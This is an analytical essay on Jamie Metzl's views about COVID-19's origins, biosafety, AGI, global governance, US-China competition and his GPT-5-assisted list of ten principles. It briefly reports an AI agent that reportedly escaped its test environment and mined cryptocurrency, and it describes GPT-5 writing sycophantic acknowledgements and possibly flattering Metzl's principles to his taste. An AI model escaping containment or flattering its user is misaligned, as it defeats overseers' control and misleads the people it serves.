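The argument that Covid-19 came from a laboratory rests partly on geography. The Wuhan Institute of Virology held one of the world's largest collections of bat coronavirus samples, while the bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives live more than 1,000 kilometres away, in southern China and Laos. The institute did some of its coronavirus research at a lower safety level than many specialists think wise. In 2018 its scientists were partners in an application for American military funding that included a plan to give bat coronaviruses a feature like one that helps the pandemic virus enter human cells. The funding agency rejected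 the application, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. China has withheld laboratory records and early patient data. Nobody has found an infected animal that could have passed the virus to people, whereas researchers found infected civets within months of the 2003 SARS outbreak.

The case for natural spillover also relies on geography. Michael Worobey and colleagues (2022) mapped where people who fell ill in December 2019 lived and found that their homes clustered around the Huanan seafood market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Traders there sold live raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch such viruses. Researchers later found genetic material from the virus and from raccoon dogs in the same places when they analyzed swabs from the stalls. SARS had reached people through a similar trade. However, the swabs can't show that the animals were infected, and an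 infected person could have brought the virus to the crowded market. Doctors also looked for cases near the market first, which may have exaggerated the cluster, though Worobey and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the pattern.

Both explanations involve a coincidence. If the virus came from wildlife, it happened to emerge in a city with a leading laboratory for such viruses. A laboratory origin would mean that the first known cluster happened to form around one of the few markets in a city of 11 million people that sold suitable live animals. Further argument over the same maps probably can't settle the question, but better records from the laboratory or the animal trade could.

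The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not properly investigate the laboratory hypothesis or rule it out, because China had not supplied information it requested, including hundreds of early virus sequences and details of safety at the Wuhan laboratories. The members did not all agree. One resigned, and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

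US intelligence agencies are also divided:

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate | 2021 |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural | Low | 2023 |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low | 2023 |
| CIA | Research-related | Low | January 2025 |

Low confidence means the information is too thin or poorly corroborated for a firm conclusion. The CIA published its judgement days after John Ratcliffe, who had chaired the Heritage commission on which Metzl served, became its director, but the agency's analysts had done the work under the previous administration. Metzl was right in 2020 that the question deserved a serious investigation, but his further claim that an accident is the more likely answer remains unproven.

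### Biosafety without an answer

Metzl's proposals for biosafety don't depend on that answer. He wants closer oversight of high-risk research on pathogens, and investigators who can quickly reach the source of an outbreak. Both make sense as long as a serious accident is possible, and it is. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. Nine people fell ill and one died.

The chance of at least one outbreak from a laboratory accident can be written as:

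P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that one laboratory starts an outbreak in one year, and N is the number of laboratories multiplied by the number of years. For 50 laboratories over 20 years, N is 1,000. With an invented p of one in 5,000, P is about 18 per cent. If p is one in 500, P is about 86 per cent. A risk that looks negligible at any one laboratory can therefore be large for the world. If AI leads more laboratories to work with more engineered pathogens, N goes up, and each laboratory has to become safer to keep P the same.

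The origin of COVID-19 still affects how strict the rules should be. Proof of a laboratory accident would be a reason to raise estimates of both p and the possible damage, and would strengthen the case for stopping some experiments altogether. Proof of natural spillover would make it more urgent to spend the same money on reducing risks from the wildlife trade.

### "AGI is BS"

Metzl is less worried about AI as a rival to humanity. On The Jordan Harbinger Show he said "AGI is BS", though he still expects AI systems to do "incredible superhuman things in many areas". He pictures human and machine abilities as two circles that partly overlap, and thinks people and machines should each do what they do best, so that neither becomes a second-rate version of the other. He calls anxiety about AI "totally justified" because society has entered a massive experiment very quickly, but he considers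 it destructive to believe that AI will take over everything and that humans are finished.

In his Spectator article *Smarter machines are going to need wiser humans*, Metzl argues that AGI has no agreed scientific definition and that the term wrongly ranks all intelligence on a single scale. This is fair, since a system can be brilliant at one task and poor at another. But his own definition shifts. On the podcast he defined AGI as machines that do "most" or all cognitive tasks better than the average human, then attacked the idea that machines will do everything humans can do. A system could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second. His argument doesn't apply to such a system, which is enough to put people out of work or make AI hard to control.

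His other reason is that humans embody almost four billion years of evolution, and that much of what we know is never put into words. Two people in a room exchange far more than a transcript can record. This is a good reason to expect machines to be different from us, but it doesn't show that they can't do the same cognitive work by other means. Metzl also calls the idea of AGI an insult to "the majesty of what a human is", which is a statement about human worth and doesn't help predict what a machine will be able to do.

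The mathematics results of 2026 are a useful test of AI because mathematicians had long thought major proofs needed deep human insight. At the end of August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* still put "true novelty" largely beyond AI's reach, but guessed that this would change "sooner rather than later". In November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

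Metzl can correctly reply that he predicted superhuman performance in many areas. In his post *What AI's Math Breakthroughs Reveal About Our Future*, he tells readers whose minds are spinning to "buckle up", because the spinning "is about to get much faster". But he hasn't named a cognitive task that he expects to stay in the human circle, so he can redraw the circles after every new result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) loses patience with people who keep doing this. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved major mathematical problems.

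Metzl's side has a better argument than the ones he uses. Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects AI to leave humans "at best, like pets", but he acknowledges that progress may be slower where computers can't check the answers. A computer can't verify that a treaty is wise or that a grieving friend feels understood the way it can verify a proof. If training depends on that kind of checking, mathematics may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve at everything else.

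Metzl also says that people still value human chess although machines play it better. That is true and gives people a reason to keep playing, but it doesn't protect jobs that exist because their results are useful. Mathematicians now face the same distinction. Scientific American reported that Terence Tao, one of the most prominent mathematicians, urged his colleagues to ask why they do mathematics. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that asking "what will happen to mathematics?" turns researchers into spectators, and that they should decide what they want to happen. This is very close to Metzl's case against fatalism. The argument works even if machines become better at every proof, so Metzl doesn't need to claim that "AGI is BS" to make it.

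Metzl has much less to say about losing control of AI. In Hachette Book Group's interview, he called a future in which AIs treat humans as our ancestors treated the Neanderthals "one possibility" and said he could imagine many better ones. By 2026 he rejected the idea that humans are the new Neanderthals, telling Harbinger, "I just don't buy it". Harbinger had opened that interview by bringing up an AI agent that had reportedly escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Metzl agreed that such concerns were well justified, then turned to how he had written his book with GPT-5. He frames the question as "how do we use it?" and so assumes that people will remain the ones using it. Later in the same interview he said AI, unlike electricity or the computer, "has agency".

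## The governance he proposes, and the rivalry between the United States and China

Metzl set out his first plan for governing biotechnology in *Brave New World War*, a 2008 essay in the American policy journal Democracy. He warned of a genetic arms race. If one country had soldiers who needed only an hour of sleep a night, he argued, its rivals would not wait thirty years to see how the experiment turned out. He proposed a "Genetic Heritage Safeguard Treaty" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to help them develop nuclear energy.

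### A treaty on the nuclear model

In Metzl's version, countries ahead in genetics would share their basic science with countries that accepted common rules. He suggested banning reproductive cloning and requiring that any change scientists make to an embryo be one the child can't pass on. Each member would write the rules into its own law. Institutions in countries outside the treaty would lose research grants from member states, and their students might lose access to genetics programmes abroad. A member that allowed systematic violations might face stiff economic sanctions. A committee of experts and ethicists would report every year, and governments would regularly renegotiate the list of abuses.

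Democracy (2008) credited the essay with prompting a House hearing that June. Metzl was more cautious in his testimony there than in the essay. According to the hearing record, *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008), he called it "premature" to draft a treaty because nobody could yet make designer babies, and instead asked for a commission on the national security implications. He also warned that private groups might do the work on ships in international waters, a problem he had left out of the essay. Edward Royce, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought enforcement "may be impossible".

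Royce's doubt can be put as a simple condition. A treaty deters a country from cheating only if

p × s > g

where p is the chance that others catch it, s is the cost of the sanctions and g is what it gains by cheating. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium and look for enrichment plants, so p is fairly high. Editing an embryo takes little more than a laboratory and a fertility clinic, and the child looks like any other. If inspectors would catch one secret programme in ten, the sanctions have to cost ten times what the programme is worth. The countries best able to cheat would also be scientifically advanced, so they would lose least if others stopped sharing their science.

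Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, replied in the same journal with *The Genetics of Fear*, which called the treaty "unnecessary and potentially dangerous". Richard Hayes of the Center for Genetics and Society, who testified alongside Metzl, wanted international rules but disagreed with him about how much consensus already existed. Metzl told the subcommittee that a lack of consensus had blocked progress. Hayes had found that 97 per cent of the 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, already banned reproductive cloning and 83 per cent banned heritable modification. But most countries in the world had no policy, and a treaty could have helped there.

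Metzl kept the idea of an arms race. When Chinese scientists reported in 2015 that they had edited non-viable human embryos, he posted *Has the Genetic Arms Race Begun?* in response. But the treaty was no longer central to his proposals. In *Hacking Darwin* he called for a species-wide dialogue, and in *Superconvergence* the international agency he wants is one part of a much wider scheme. In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance* he argues that people can't solve the whole problem at once and so must build institutions "from the ground up".

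### Who would act, and with what power

| Level | What Metzl asks for | Source of power | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Think critically, join the public debate, press leaders to act | Votes and public pressure | Nothing happens |
| Companies | Follow common standards and answer for harm | Control of their own products | Liability, but he gives no rule for it |
| National governments | Set laws, standards and incentives, and help people who lose their jobs | Legislation and public money | Legal penalties, which he doesn't specify |
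| International bodies | Watch for outbreaks, send experts, develop common norms | Whatever member states grant them | He gives no answer |

The missing answer matters most at the international level. In a March 2020 post called *Declaration of Global Interdependence*, Metzl said he wanted a health organisation that would send a team to work with local authorities at the first sign of an outbreak. He also complained that China had waited at least four days to tell the WHO about the new coronavirus and another 42 to let in the first WHO team. A WHO with more money and staff would still have had to wait for permission. His plan needs a right of entry or a penalty for refusing it, but he proposed neither, whereas the 2008 treaty included sanctions.

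On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Metzl opposed a universal basic income because he thinks people get a sense of accomplishment from work. He would rather governments guarantee services such as health care, education and retraining.

Metzl cites Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields internet companies from liability for most of what their users post, as a mistake not to repeat. He blames it for letting social media companies build algorithms that hold people's attention regardless of the harm. The law can't be the whole explanation, since the same feeds spread in countries without a similar law. It is also an imperfect precedent for AI because it covers what other people write. A chatbot composes its own answers, so courts may well refuse to protect its maker. Metzl's argument about timing is stronger. Congress passed the law before the large platforms existed, and by the time the harm was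 obvious, a huge industry depended on it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Metzl considered both of Anthropic's concerns legitimate, but he thought it "insane" to rely on one supplier among thousands to behave ethically. He compared this to letting a screw manufacturer decide when the military may use its screws. He wanted standards for every supplier, and perhaps international standards too. They would have to be "pretty permissive", he said, because Ukraine would lose the war if it limited the autonomy of its weapons and Russia didn't.

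Common standards would be more reliable than one company's ethical limits, since a customer can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did. If the Pentagon wrote those standards, the buyer would be setting its own limits. Congress could write them instead, but Metzl didn't say who should, and until somebody does, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit there is. He has supported suppliers' conditions elsewhere, as when his WHO committee encouraged patent holders to refuse licences for unethical uses.

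Metzl's argument from Ukraine is the same one he made about enhanced soldiers in 2008, that a country can't hold back while its rival goes ahead. In 2008 he saw this as a reason to seek a treaty, but in 2026 he used it mainly to argue for loose rules, even though a limit that bound both sides would remove the disadvantage he fears.

### OneShared.World

Metzl founded OneShared.World in 2020 because he thought national governments and the UN needed a third partner, a democratic movement representing humanity as a whole. He wrote the first draft of its declaration on 20 March and planned to put it on a wiki-like platform for public editing, much as Iceland had invited the public to help write a constitution in 2011. On 1 April, 130 people from 23 countries joined a video call. They set up working groups, one of which began a new text.

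The organisation released the Declaration of Interdependence on 12 May, less than eight weeks after Metzl's draft. Its press release, *Declaring COVID-19 the Ultimate Failure of Leadership* (2020), credits hundreds of contributors. The Declaration calls on the leaders of all countries, the UN, the G7 and the G20 to make its principles central to their agendas. The principles, all of which a government could endorse without changing any policy, include a system to predict, prevent and respond to shared existential threats, a sustainable environment, and equitable education and health care for everyone.

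Hadassah Magazine's *Wider World* put the membership at 5,000, at a time when the world had 7.7 billion people. Early on, Metzl asked how people living under authoritarian governments could take part, and admitted that he had no complete answer.

The organisation's clearest claim to have influenced governments is about water. In July 2020 it began a campaign for clean water, sanitation, hygiene and pandemic protection for everyone by 2030. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, acknowledged at their Riyadh summit that access to clean water is "critical to overcome the pandemic". In *Ground-breaking G20 Commitment to Water, Sanitation and Hygiene for all* (2020), OneShared.World announced that the leaders had adopted language it provided, with strong support from India.

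It may have helped, but others were already promoting the idea. In September the G20's agriculture and water ministers had recognised the importance of water and hygiene in tackling the pandemic, and health agencies had been urging people to wash their hands since the outbreak began. The leaders' paragraph also includes no funding or deadline, and it supports sharing good practice "on a voluntary basis". The G20 (2024) admitted in a call to action in July 2024 that the world was off track to reach universal access by 2030.

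OneShared.World built an international network, and by late 2020 the Declaration was available in 19 languages. DNA India's *Ground-Breaking Global Consultations on WASHPAP* (2021) describes how it also consulted young people, including a group aged 12 to 18 from four Indian cities. None of this shows that a government changed a law or a budget because of OneShared.World.

### The AI Ten Commandments

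Metzl worked with GPT-5 on his next attempt at principles for all humanity. He asked it to draw on all of recorded history and every religious and moral tradition, and to name ten principles that would bring the most peace, happiness and flourishing if everyone followed them. Over thousands of exchanges, he then asked it what each principle meant and where it came from.

He also used the model to help write drafts. After uploading samples of his writing, he would give it a thesis and a list of points, ask for a few paragraphs, edit them and ask how to improve the result. He later cut 40 per cent of the draft, rewrote the rest and hired two editors. His agent told him that no traditional publisher would accept both an AI co-author and a schedule of eight or nine months, so he started his own publishing company.

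Some of the principles call for compassion and dignity for every being, doing no harm, truth and humility, generosity, and understanding before judging. The others concern fair and forgiving ways to settle conflicts, harmony with nature, wisdom over dominance, inner growth and the freedom of others, and the sacredness of life.

Metzl presents his principles as a complement to the biblical commandments, which he admires but thinks need exceptions, such as lying to Nazis who are looking for someone in hiding. His own list has the same problem, because one principle requires truthfulness and another requires protecting the vulnerable, and the two conflict in that situation. "Do no harm" also gives little help in deciding how much autonomy to allow an armed drone.

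He told Harbinger that a hundred wise people from around the world could do the same job, but that there is "a weird kind of legitimacy" in asking GPT-5, which he likened to "a neutral arbiter" and to the automated system that calls balls and strikes in baseball. That system works because baseball's officials have defined the strike zone and cameras can measure where the ball went, whereas GPT-5 had no agreed definition of flourishing to apply and nothing to measure.

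The model also learned only from text that its developers could collect, much of it recent and in English, not from all of human history. Many indigenous traditions, including some that Metzl was delighted to find in its answers, were passed on by word of mouth, and the written record often comes from outsiders. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues tested an earlier GPT model on questions from an international survey of values and found that its answers were most like those of people in Western, rich and educated societies. GPT-5 may be better, but Metzl can't assume that it is.

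OpenAI also trained the model to give answers that people rate highly and to avoid causing offence. Such training would tend to produce ten principles that hardly anyone could object to, whether or not the world's traditions agree. Metzl himself warns that OpenAI will have to earn far more money, and that advertising may start to influence its models' advice.

When Metzl invited GPT-5 to write its own acknowledgements, it thanked him. He told it that the paragraph was "really sycophantic", but that it felt good. A model that flatters its user may also have shaped the principles to his taste over thousands of exchanges. People with different beliefs could check this by putting the original question to several companies' models in several languages and seeing which principles recur. The list of principles would still lack the authority of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments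 debated and voted on in 1948. Eight countries abstained, so there is a public record of which ones had reservations.

### Competing with China

Metzl told Harbinger, "I am an accelerationist," but he objects to a race that consists only of building better models. He compares this to driving a sports car with your foot always on the accelerator, which makes you the fastest on the street until you crash. He thinks countries compete as whole societies, so a country also has to use AI well in government and the military, protect its businesses from hackers and keep society from breaking down.

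This gives a government a selfish reason to regulate, which is useful when appeals to the common good have failed. It helps less when safety and speed do conflict. If a safeguard would delay American models by six months, Metzl's principle gives no basis for deciding whether to accept the delay.

Metzl most fears that China will get so far ahead that it could neutralise American systems and set the standards for everyone else. He argues that American technology in the Second World War, including radar and the atomic bomb, put the United States in a position to shape the institutions that followed, and that a Chinese lead would in the same way produce a world with less freedom and more state control. Standards can outlast the lead that produced them, because a country that has built its hospitals around one supplier's AI will find it expensive to switch. But in late 2026 the best Chinese models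 were still some months behind the American ones, far from the dominance he describes.

In biotechnology, he is more worried about the present. He says the United States is handing decades of innovation to China through excessive restrictions and hostility to mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and called for at least $15 billion of public spending over five years. Its vice chair, Michelle Rozo (2025), told a House subcommittee that China was catching up and was already ahead in some key areas. The commission's chair, Senator Todd Young (2025), called biotechnology "the next phase" of the competition. Their testimony supports Metzl's view of where the industry is heading. But Congress had asked the commission about national security, so the commission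 started from the rivalry and had little reason to consider whether another approach might work better.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, rejects the idea of a race. In *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), he and the analyst Paul Triolo argue that American export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from advancing, and that both countries would gain more from cooperation. Their case is strongest for dangers that cross borders, such as an engineered pathogen, which would threaten both countries no matter which had the better AI models. But cooperation requires governments to share bad news, and China's refusal to release early COVID-19 data is a reason to doubt that it would do so.

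Metzl wants the United States to lead every technological revolution, and he also wants all countries to put their common interests first. To a Chinese official, this could easily look like American dominance described in kinder terms. His best reply is that in the 1940s the United States, then the most powerful country, used its strength to help build the UN and other shared institutions. Interdependent countries need shared institutions, somebody has to build them, and he thinks a democracy is more likely to build ones that protect people's rights. The Declaration is compatible with American leadership because he meant it to complement national governments rather than replace them.

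The reply holds only if the United States uses its lead that way. Metzl himself says Americans are now "taking the pickaxe to" the order they built, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO. More powerful AI would not by itself make an American government rejoin it. Any treaty on genetic enhancement or military AI would also need China to sign, and China has little reason to do so if it expects the United States to write all the standards.

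### The rules that exist in 2026

The WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. It is meant to improve cooperation on preventing outbreaks and sharing vaccines, but it doesn't give the WHO power to change a country's laws or order a lockdown, or create the right of entry that Metzl's rapid-response team would need. Countries can't sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, and 60 countries must then ratify it for it to take effect.

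For AI, the UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel resembles the expert committee in Metzl's 2008 plan, except that it isn't part of a treaty. It can assess the evidence but can't give orders to companies or countries. The United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

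American states have gone further in specifying who must do what. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California has had a similar law since January 2026, but it allows 15 days for most reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

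These laws set penalties, which Metzl does not specify, but the amounts are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Bad publicity may well cost the company more than the fine. The laws apply only to AI developers, so a clinic that sells embryo scores or a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses has no duties under them.
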